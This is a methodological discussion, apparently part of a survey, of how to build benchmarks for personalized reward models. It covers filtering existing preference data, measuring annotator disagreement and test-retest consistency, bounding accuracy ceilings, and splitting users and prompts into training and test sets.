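The most informative pairs also vary from user to user. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each new question for a simulated user based on what their method was still unsure about. They reached the same accuracy with 15 questions as random selection did with more than 40. This works well for collecting context labels, but every user should get the same test pairs, or differences in difficulty will affect the comparison.

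### Filtering existing conversations

A cheaper option is to start with conversations that already exist and keep the pairs that look suitable. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench this way from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They applied three filters in turn, with these results:

| After this step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
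| User filter | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Personalizable filter | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Quality filter | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

(The starting figure for PRISM is identical to that dataset's number of rated responses, so it is probably not a count of pairs.)

The user filter requires at least five preference pairs per person. Some minimum is unavoidable, but this one removes over 90% of Chatbot Arena users and leaves the site's regulars. Ryan and colleagues note that many people visit the site to test models rather than to ask ordinary questions. The filter removes few people from PRISM because PRISM paid participants to hold several conversations.

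For the personalizable filter, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and answered the question "Could two completely reasonable people disagree on which of these responses is better?" It removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers, and kept requests for stories, opinions and explanations. This concentrates the benchmark on prompts where taste should matter, but relies on a language model to judge what people can disagree about. Its decisions were right on 83% of a set of examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, so roughly one in six may be wrong. Scores on the pairs it kept also overstate how much personalization would help in ordinary use, since the filter discarded 61% of the remaining pairs from Chatbot Arena and 49% of those from PRISM.

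For the quality filter, five language models judge every pair in both orders. The filter removes a pair only if all five agree, so a pair that splits them four to one stays in, even though Ryan and colleagues describe the surviving pairs as ones with high disagreement. They wanted to discard pairs in which one response is obviously bad and cases where a user seems to have picked nonsense by mistake.

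This step is the hardest to justify, because disagreement between language models is a poor substitute for disagreement between people. Judges may split on a pair because it divides opinion, but they may also split because the two responses are almost equally good, which makes a user's choice close to random. If the filter removes pairs on which all five judges opposed the user, as its stated aim implies, it deletes some of the most unusual choices in the data, which personalization is supposed to capture.

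The quality filter also affects the scores. It removed pairs that all five judge models found easy. Llama-3.3-70B was one of those judges, so a low score was to be expected when Ryan and colleagues later tested it as a generic baseline. It predicted only 57% of the Chatbot Arena labels and 54% of the PRISM labels. A reward model that they trained on the same data sources, without any information about the user, reached 71% on Chatbot Arena. Much of what remains after three filters is therefore predictable from the text alone. Because each pair has a label from only one user, we can't check how many of the remaining pairs are contested.

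### Writing responses to fit or miss a user's wishes

Researchers can also write pairs that divide users instead of searching for them. Ma and colleagues did this for Personalized RewardBench (not to be confused with Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench). They started from LaMP-QA, in which each question comes with the user's earlier questions and a rubric listing about five points the user wants the answer to address. For each question, they gave Gemini-3-Flash the rubric twice, telling it to follow the rubric in one response and avoid it in the other. The response that follows the rubric counts as the preferred one.

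The benchmark has 2,830 of these pairs, covering arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Five annotators split up the pairs and rated each response from 1 to 5 on factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit to the rubric. A sixth person oversaw corrections, and 156 pairs needed at least one response rewritten. The preferred responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 on fit to the rubric across the three subjects, and the rejected ones averaged between 1.44 and 1.49.

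In Ma and colleagues' own ratings, the rejected responses scored lower on helpfulness by 0.40 points in lifestyle, 0.50 in arts and 0.67 in society. They also scored about a third to half a point lower on relevance and somewhat lower on factuality. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the two responses differ only in personal fit. Annotators who had just seen a response miss the rubric may have marked it down on everything else. But it is also hard to write an equally good answer while leaving out five things the person asking wanted to know.

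The results of generic models suggest that the paired responses differ in more than personal fit. If they differed only in that, and users' wishes were equally likely to favour either response, models with no information about the user should score about 50%. Given only the question and the two responses, Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred one 72.4% of the time in arts, 75.9% in lifestyle and 75.5% in society. It had also written the responses, but that can't be the main reason for its scores, because InternLM2-7B, a much smaller reward model, reached 66.0%, 71.7% and 75.0%.

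Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal preferences and general good sense. In one of their examples, a user has a problem at work, and the user's rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The preferred response encourages a constructive conversation, while the rejected one discusses technical matters. Most people would prefer the first response for any user. Ma and colleagues argue that the overlap is limited because Gemini-3-Flash scores between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the rubric, and they attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to preferences specific to the user.

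That gap does show that the rubric contains information that generic models can't infer. But near-perfect accuracy with the rubric mainly confirms that Gemini followed its instructions when it wrote the responses. A deployed system would have only the user's history, and these results don't show how much of the gap it could close with that. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding the raw history to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. When they trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the history, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level reached without the history.

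Ma and colleagues also checked whether models could exploit differences in style. The two responses in a pair share much of their wording, and the preferred one has 1.6 to 1.8 times as much word overlap with the rubric as the rejected one. Simple classifiers that saw only function words (such as "the" and "of"), or only features like length and punctuation, could tell preferred responses from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the two kinds of response do differ in style, although Ma and colleagues interpret the result as showing that style isn't a reliable guide.

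In a more convincing check, another language model rewrote every response in different words. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that they were not relying on particular phrasing. However, for three of the models, the accuracy reported for the original responses in this check differs by five to seven points from the average in the main results. This difference is unexplained and is more than twice the largest effect of rewriting. Rewriting also preserves content, so a less helpful response would still be less helpful afterwards.

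The more serious limitation is that each user contributes only one question, so none of the 2,830 pairs has a second user who would prefer the response that the first rejected. A stricter design would take two users with different wishes, write one response for each, and show both responses to both users. If each user prefers the response written for them, a baseline that ignores the user would pick the same response for both and score exactly 50%, regardless of the quality of either response. Any higher score would have to come from information about the user.

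### Measuring disagreement

With a shared questionnaire, researchers can measure how much users disagree before they test any technique. Dong and colleagues use three measures:

- The share of contested pairs, on which at least one user's choice differs from the others'.
- The share of pairs with at least 30% dissent, meaning that at least 30% of users oppose the majority.
- Each user's agreement with the majority, which is the fraction of pairs on which that user made the more popular choice. Dong and colleagues classify anyone below 50% as a minority user.

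All three depend on the size of the panel. Suppose that a fraction q of some large population prefers response A. The chance that n randomly chosen people don't all agree is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.9, a panel of five will disagree on 41% of such pairs, and a panel of eight from the same population will disagree on 57%. Panel size also affects the 30% threshold, which requires two dissenters in a panel of five or six but three in a panel of eight.

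Agreement with the majority has a less obvious problem, because each user's own vote helps to decide what the majority is. Imagine five people who choose at random on every pair. From the point of view of any one of them, the other four split two against two with probability 6/16, or 37.5%. That person's vote then breaks the tie, so they always agree with the majority. In the remaining 62.5% of cases the other four have already settled the result, and the person agrees with it half the time. The total is

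0.375 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.6875.

So five people with no preferences at all would each appear to agree with the majority 68.75% of the time. If researchers instead compare each person with the majority of the other four, and count a tie as half an agreement, the figure is 50%, as it should be. The effect fades slowly as panels grow:

| Panel size | Contested pairs if 90% of people prefer the same response | Contested pairs if everyone chooses at random | Agreement with a majority that includes one's own vote, if everyone chooses at random |
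|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 94% | 69% |
| 6 | 47% | 97% | 66% |
| 8 | 57% | 99% | 64% |
| 20 | 88% | Nearly 100% | 59% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 54% |

The chance that two randomly chosen users disagree about a pair does not have this problem. If k out of n users prefer A, this chance is 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)). In the worked example, it is 30/56, or 54%, for a pair that splits the eight users five to three. The average over all pairs does not rise or fall systematically with the size of the panel, so researchers can use it to compare benchmarks with panels of different sizes.

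Researchers should also avoid using the same labels for both choosing pairs and scoring. In a hypothetical example, all eight users share one taste but carelessly pick their less preferred response 20% of the time. About 20% of pairs would then show at least 30% dissent by chance. A researcher who started with 300 pairs and kept the most divided would collect about 60 pairs whose disagreement came only from careless errors, and a benchmark made of them would not measure personalization. Researchers can avoid this by using labels from a separate pilot group to choose pairs.

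### Reading the published figures

Dong and colleagues report these figures for three datasets. The last column adds what random choices would produce in a panel of that size.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | Agreement with the majority | Agreement if choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 66% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | 69% |
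| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 64% |

Users in Personalized Soups agree with the majority less often than the roughly 66% expected if they all labeled at random. Dong and colleagues suggest conflicting preferences or noise as the cause. Agreement this low requires users who systematically oppose one another, so independent noise alone can't explain it. That fits a dataset built from opposed preferences. When two users with opposite preferences label the same pair, their votes cancel out, so there is rarely a clear majority.

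For TL;DR, it matters how many of the five annotators rated each pair, but Dong and colleagues do not say. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which introduced the data, mentions shared ratings only for a subset of the training pairs, where enough people rated the same pair to take the most common vote of three. The sample record in OpenAI's documentation for the dataset contains one worker's ID and one choice. It would therefore be wrong to assume that all five annotators rated every pair.

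The published percentages offer some clues. A pair can be contested without reaching 30% dissent only if at least four people rated it, because with three ratings a lone dissenter already makes up 33%. The gap between 49% and 27% therefore means that at least 22% of the pairs in the calculation had four or more ratings. If every pair had five, then 51% were unanimous, 22% split four to one and 27% split three to two. Average agreement with the majority would be

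0.51 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.85,

which falls inside the published range of 81% to 87%. The likeliest reading is that the figures describe only pairs that all five people rated, which may be a small part of the 179,000 comparisons listed for the dataset.

On that reading, leaving out each person's own vote lowers the average agreement from 85% to about 77%, and two randomly chosen annotators disagree on 25% of pairs. These people differ more than the published range suggests, though not necessarily in taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers who designed the task agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion is unlikely to remove a fixed difference in taste, so much of the original disagreement probably came from close calls and missed details.

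PersonalLLM has the opposite pattern, with many contested pairs but few that divide the users evenly. The eight users in this version are individual reward models. One of them agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so its dissent may account for much of the 87%.

With the most training data, Dong and colleagues' best personalized reward model beat the generic one by 37 percentage points on Personalized Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but TL;DR gained far less than PersonalLLM even though it has more pairs with at least 30% dissent. PersonalLLM's dissenters never contradict themselves, so a technique can learn to predict them. Some of the dissent in TL;DR may not be repeatable, which would leave less room for personalization.

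## Collecting labels from each user and checking that they repeat

A personalized reward model can reliably predict only the choices a user would make again. If one of the eight users in the worked example would answer a question differently next week, no technique can be sure of getting that label right. The way researchers ask for labels affects how many repeat, and the most direct way to measure how many do is to ask the same person some of the questions twice.

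### Asking for the user's own opinion

Most annotation guidelines try to make people agree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate two sources of disagreement. Annotation errors come from carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and better training can reduce them. "Human label variation" comes from real ambiguity and differences in outlook, and they think datasets should preserve it. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came purely from error.

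A personalized benchmark needs instructions that reduce labeling errors without reducing the real variation between users. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to each of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal history and one without. The instructions read, "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user." That wording is worth copying, but participants had just read that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have made them look for that difference.

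Asking which response is more "helpful" is riskier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They could disagree consistently because they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics for ordinary annotation and, where needed, explicit priorities such as accuracy over fluency. Such instructions would harm a personalized benchmark, since the weight a user gives to accuracy or fluency is part of what it should measure. Researchers can still train people to use the interface, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment, as long as the practice items don't teach them which responses to like.

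### Choices and ratings

Choosing between two responses is easy to explain, and the label has the same form as the prediction a technique must make. But the label doesn't show how much better the chosen response is, and Xu and colleagues note that direct comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking text. Choosing the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment, gives three preference pairs per prompt but doesn't show how the other three compare with each other.

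Kirk and colleagues used a slider in PRISM because it encourages subjective judgement, lets people express how strongly they feel, and produces ratings that researchers can convert into rankings, but not the reverse. They hid the underlying number so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. They acknowledged that rating is more demanding than choosing, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

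Converting ratings into pairs also assumes that people would choose whatever they rate higher. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that someone can choose A over B and still give B a higher rating. One way to check for this is to collect labels in several formats from the same people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to compare four models. Participants picked the best of four opening responses, continued talking to all four models, then ranked the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100. A small benchmark could use direct choices as its test labels, since accuracy is measured against choices, and collect ratings on a subset.

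Pairs derived from one set of responses are not independent labels. Ranking four responses produces six pairs but has only 24 possible outcomes, compared with 64 for six independent pairs. Choosing the best of four produces three pairs but has only four possible outcomes, compared with eight for three independent pairs. Pairs from the same set also share errors. If a user misreads response A and rates it 30 points too low, the rating differences in all three pairs that include A shift by 30 points. When rating errors are independent and have equal variance, the errors in A's lead over B and A's lead over C have a correlation of 0.5. Researchers should therefore keep each set together when they split the data, and count sets instead of pairs when they calculate uncertainty.

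### Ties and strength of preference

Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the pairs they labeled differently, one annotator called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

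If a benchmark forces a choice, a user who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend an "unsure" option. But it isn't obvious how to score a tie when measuring accuracy, and some people use the option more readily than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that remained after quality checks were ties, so a test without ties would leave out 18% of the cases, probably the hardest ones.

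A practical compromise is to ask users which response they prefer, then whether the preference is strong, slight or negligible. Every pair then has a usable label, and researchers can report accuracy separately for each strength. "I can't judge this" should be a separate answer, because not understanding a response is different from liking two responses equally.

### Running the sessions

Responses should appear in random order, and repeated comparisons should reverse the original order. Someone who always picks the response on the left would repeat every choice if the order stayed the same, but none if it was reversed. Kirk and colleagues also gave the models in PRISM-X new anonymous names in each round so that impressions from one conversation would not carry over to the next.

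Attention checks should have a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, uses a question with a verifiable answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some items showed the same response twice. They gave the maximum score to 46 of these 48 items.

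Disagreeing with other people is not a sign of inattention. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six annotators and excluded one because that person agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves. This is defensible when the aim is a common reference, but in a personalized benchmark it could remove the user who most needs personalization. Better criteria can still exclude many judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 because of failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

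Ghafouri and colleagues advise placing at least 20 other items between the two showings of a repeated item, and using separate sessions where possible. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. Those two figures suit annotators who label hundreds of items. In the worked example, 5–8% of 100 items is only five to eight repeats, and reaching 20 would mean repeating a fifth of the questionnaire.

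Repeat labels have to come from the same person. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each. The two estimates matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97, but the paper warns that this is not a ceiling on human performance. If everyone picked A at random 60% of the time, both halves of a large sample would show about 60% for A, even though no individual's choices were predictable.

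Whether labels repeat also depends on the type of question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar two texts were, so the result is little evidence of how stable their preferences would be.

A personalized benchmark also has to link all of a user's labels, which makes each person easier to identify. PRISM used pseudonymous IDs and asked participants to leave out names and addresses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a stricter protocol because its data include personal memories. Participants could edit their profiles before submitting them, and reviewers must consider whether ordinary details, such as a job and a location, could together identify someone. If removing a detail would change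 the reason for a preference, the protocol withholds the whole comparison. This is sensible because the label would otherwise describe a choice between texts the user never saw. With such precautions, researchers should release each person's individual labels, as Xu and colleagues urge, along with ties, repeats and the order of presentation.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few datasets include planned repeats, but in some, the same person happens to have rated nearly the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. They counted two prompts rated by the same person as a match if their similarity was at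 least 0.9 in PRISM or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They classed a match as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

By this standard, 136 of 683 matches in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent matches in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the rest, participants may have liked one response more than the other. In a robustness check, the same 0.9 threshold produced 43,933 PRISM matches, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. With so many matches, most probably pair different responses to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to rate differently.

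The PluriHarms matches come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differ in harmfulness. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One of these pairs is about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and its two wordings received average scores of 80 and 65, so annotators as a group apparently didn't consider them equivalent.

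The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about a celebrity as a role model, rated 87 and 54 |
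| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood the task or didn't read carefully | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is not yet firm | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

All 44 cases are in the table because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of the inconsistencies, not of PRISM's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses. The three ratings of the "Hello" reply form three pairs, so one participant may account for three of the 44 cases.

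The categories depend on the researchers' judgement of what someone could plausibly care about. The researchers classified every inconsistency about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude because they reasoned that such exchanges give people nothing to prefer. But PRISM participants rated several responses side by side, and someone might reasonably rate the same greeting higher beside poor alternatives than beside good ones. That would shift the ratings without changing which response the person preferred, so a 15-point change in a rating doesn't necessarily reverse a preference pair.

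Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for instance by giving each annotator a separate reliability. They reply that the categories need different treatment, because researchers should drop a non-attitude but can learn something from a constructed preference. They also argue that the noise skews ratings in one direction, since less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because inconsistency here means how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones within a theme would therefore look inconsistent.

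Inattention does not fully explain the results, though it could still account for many individual cases. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions and shorter sessions can help a user who is tired but not one who has no opinion about a greeting.

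Averaging out noise over many annotators doesn't help a personalized benchmark, which has to predict each user separately. Some would also object to the cost of checking for noise, which Ghafouri and colleagues estimate at an extra 5–10% for a light programme of repeats. They agree that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or how much they affect trained models.

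### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a planned retest. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Strong preferences repeated in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) and slight ones in 17 of 29 (58.6%).

This sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable, though it makes sense that they would be. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 even if all 75 comparisons are treated as independent. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on strong preferences, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out more than half of the cases in which users had a preference.

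The 68% repeat rate might be lower for more ordinary pairs, because a language model had picked each participant's 15 pairs from 100 candidates, favouring those in which memory made a substantial difference to the response. All 75 retested comparisons began as definite preferences, so an answer of "about the same" the second time counted as a failure to repeat. The published figures don't separate these answers from reversals.

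### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose a person picks response A from a given pair with probability p each time they are asked. The best possible predictor always predicts the response that this person picks more often, so it is right with probability q, the larger of p and 1 − p. The accuracy ceiling is the average of q over all the people and pairs in the test.

A retest measures something slightly different. If the two sessions are independent given p, the person makes the same choice twice with probability

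q² + (1 − q)².

To connect the two, let m = 2q − 1. This is 0 when the choice is a coin toss and 1 when it never changes. Substituting gives

ceiling = (1 + average of m) / 2

agreement = (1 + average of m²) / 2.

With 68% agreement, the average of m² is 0.36. The average of m is at least 0.36, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It is at most √0.36 = 0.6, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The ceiling is therefore between (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 68% and (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%.

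When people agree with themselves on 68% of pairs, the best predictor's accuracy can be as high as 80% or as low as 68%. If people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair, they agree with themselves on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and the best predictor is right 80% of the time. If they instead never change their minds on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64%, agreement is still 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%, but the best predictor is right only 68% of the time because it can only guess the coin tosses.

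A third session would not distinguish these cases, because in both, people make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs. With four sessions, the figures are 41% and 44%, a difference only a very large study could detect.

In general, if agreement is a, the ceiling is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2:

| Preference in the first session | Agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
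|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 58.6% | 58.6% | 70.8% |
| Strong | 73.9% | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| All | 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

So test-retest agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can have. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%, but the ceiling for those pairs could be more than ten points higher, which would leave the model much more room to improve. The ceiling could even exceed the 84.6% in the table, because people may be especially likely to pick their usual favourite when they feel strongly.

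The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. Someone who tossed a coin on the first day and remembered the answer on the third would show perfect agreement, although nobody could have predicted the original choice better than half the time. Ties, by contrast, lower the estimate. If 12 of the 24 choices that didn't repeat were ties, and half of those would have repeated under a forced choice, agreement would rise to 57 of 75, or 76%, and the ceiling would be between 76% and 86%.

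Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Treating the 75 repeats as independent gives a 95% interval for agreement of about 57% to 78%, so the ceiling could be from 57% to 87%. These ranges are too narrow, because the repeats came from only ten people, some more consistent than others. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1 (an assumed value), the 75 repeats would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval for agreement would widen to roughly 54% to 82%.

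### Room for personalization

The room for personalization is the accuracy ceiling minus the generic baseline's accuracy. Dong and colleagues introduced the idea, but they used users' own consistency in place of the ceiling. If consistency means test-retest agreement, their version gives the smallest value the room could have.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides enough data for an example. One version of its model used only features of the responses, such as length, headings and quality. It predicted 67.0% of strong preferences and can serve as the generic baseline, although the language model that scored some of these features may also have seen the user's memories. With a ceiling between 73.9% and 84.6%, the room for personalization is

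73.9 − 67.0 = 6.9 points at the least, and 84.6 − 67.0 = 17.6 points at the most.

Adding features about how the responses used the person's memories raised accuracy by 5.8 points, to 72.8%. That gain covers 84% of the room between the baseline and the ceiling if the ceiling is at its lowest, but only 33% if it is at its highest, so the problem could be nearly solved or mostly unsolved. The room also depends on the baseline. An existing reward model with no access to the memories scored 58.8% on these pairs, and using it as the baseline would make the room 15 to 26 points. A better generic model could fill some of that extra room without using any information about individual users.

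Repeated labels can also show whether users differ at all. Suppose two users pick response A with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The chance that they disagree with each other, minus the average chance that each disagrees with their own earlier choice, equals (p₁ − p₂)². If users disagree with each other no more often than with themselves, the data contain no evidence of individual taste.

In TL;DR, two randomly chosen annotators probably disagree on about 25% of the pairs that all five rated. If those annotators repeated only 75% of their own choices when shown the same pairs again, all of their disagreement could be noise, in which case personalizing to each annotator would not help on TL;DR.

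### Why simulated users have a ceiling of 100%

A user simulated by a fixed rule always makes the same choice on a given pair, so m is 1 on every pair, and both agreement and the ceiling are 100%. This makes the room for personalization look much larger. In the worked example, where the generic baseline scores an invented 64%, simulated users would leave 36 points of room, compared with between 4 and 16 for eight people who repeated 68% of their choices.

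A prompted language model can give inconsistent labels for the same pair, and storing only one label per pair hides this. When GPT-5.2 predicted participants' preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, reversing the order of the responses changed its prediction on 22% of pairs. Even a consistent simulation may not match the person's preferences. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each returning participant, and its individual judgments agreed with the participants' far less than the participants agreed with themselves.

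If researchers instead draw simulated labels using Bradley-Terry probabilities, they know p for every pair and can calculate the ceiling exactly. For example, if every pair had a reward gap of 1.4, simulated users would pick the higher-scoring response about 80% of the time. They would repeat about 68% of their choices, the same rate as the ten people in the retest.

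## Dividing users, prompts and labels into training and test sets

Most benchmarks divide their examples into a training set and a test set. A personalized benchmark also has to divide its users, because a technique may predict the next choice of a user in its training data and still fail on new users.

### Four cells

The worked example can be drawn as a table with eight rows, one for each user, and 100 columns, one for each prompt. Holding out two users and 25 prompts cuts it into four cells:

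| | 75 training prompts | 25 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seen users | 450 labels | 150 labels |
| 2 held-out users | 150 labels | 50 labels |

A seen user is someone whose labels helped train the shared parts of a technique. The 450 labels from seen users on training prompts are the training set, and accuracy on them poorly predicts accuracy on other labels. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to predict the choices of two simulated users, and each prompt included four of that user's other choices. One model fitted 97% of its training labels but predicted only 53% of the labels on new prompts.

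The 150 labels from seen users on new prompts test the weakest claim, that a technique would predict these same users' choices on further prompts. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls this intra-user generalisation. The original version of the worked example tested only this claim, because all eight users supplied both training and test labels.

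The 150 labels from held-out users on training prompts can supply the context labels. They make a poor test because the technique has already been trained on six other people's labels for the same prompts. It could find a seen user who labeled prompts similarly and copy the rest of that user's labels. Testing on these labels would be fair for a service that asks everyone the same questions, but chatbot users keep asking new ones.

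Only the last 50 labels test the claim about new users, which Barreto and colleagues call inter-user generalisation. Those labels come from two people, and a technique that was equally likely to help or harm any new user would help both of them a quarter of the time. Holding out four users would give 100 such labels but cut the training set to 300. It is better to run four rounds, each holding out a different two users and training on the other six, which gives 200 test labels from all eight people.

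Benchmarks should report results for seen and held-out users separately, because averaging them can reverse a conclusion. In one simulation by Bose and colleagues, Poddar and colleagues' personalized method predicted 93.9% of seen users' choices but only 84.1% of held-out users' choices. The generic baseline predicted 87.8% and 87.2%. The personalized method has the higher average across the two groups, 89.0% to 87.5%, but the generic model would have served a new user better.

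### How published benchmarks divide their data

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe with simulated users from PersonalLLM in four steps:

1. Set aside 1,000 prompts for testing.
2. Generate 1,000 seen users, label 45 training prompts for each, and learn the shared reward functions.
3. Generate 1,000 held-out users, label nine training prompts for each, and learn only each user's weights.
4. Test both groups on the same 1,000 prompts.

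Both groups get the same test prompts, so neither gets easier questions. The response pairs differ because each user's pair consists of that user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Pairing these extremes also makes the test easier than one with randomly chosen pairs.

Shenfeld and colleagues used all four combinations of seen or held-out users and training or new pairs to test their method, PReF. They had GPT-4o play 84 users, each with two stated preferences, such as formal and concise responses, and label the same 100 response pairs for every user. They split users and pairs separately, 80% to 20%, into about 67 seen and 17 held-out users, and 80 training and 20 new pairs. Seen users' labels on training pairs form the training set, and their labels on new pairs form a validation set. Held-out users' labels on training pairs form a calibration set, which supplies the context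 labels. The final test uses about 340 labels from held-out users on new pairs.

PersonalRewardBench has no shared questionnaire, so Ryan and colleagues split the data by user. They planned to use 40% of users for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing, and balanced the three groups by how many preference pairs each user had supplied. Otherwise, most of the prolific users could land in the test group by chance, which would give techniques unusually many context labels to work with. The PRISM groups are close to the plan, with 280, 65 and 378 users, but the Chatbot Arena groups have 23, 19 and 89, so only 18% of users are in the training group.

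*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li et al., 2026) splits users into equal halves, seen and held-out, then splits each person's labels equally between learning and testing. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, splits each seen user's training labels again, adapting to the user from 10% of them and checking its predictions on the other 90%. This simulates adapting to a new user.

Barreto and colleagues used two designs. In the first, a simulated user either likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The researchers sampled 500 as held-out users and a varying number for training. In the second design, each user is a publicly available reward model. The researchers trained on all but one reward model, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until every reward model had been left out.

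| Protocol | Users in training | Held-out users | Context labels per held-out user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 | 643 | 3.9 on average |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, 84 simulated users | About 67 | About 17 | 5, 10 or 20 |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 23, plus 19 for validation | 89 | Often 5 to 15 |
| Cai and colleagues, TL;DR | 20 | 20 | 50 |
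| Barreto and colleagues, 13 features | Varied | 500 | 10 to 50 |
| Barreto and colleagues, reward models as users | 7 or 9 | 1 per round | 50 |

### Designs that never test a new user

Training one reward model per user provides no model to test on a new user, so Dong and colleagues' strong results for this approach apply only to users who had already supplied many labels. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model from scratch for each new user, and each model needed more than 500 comparisons from that user to reach its full accuracy.

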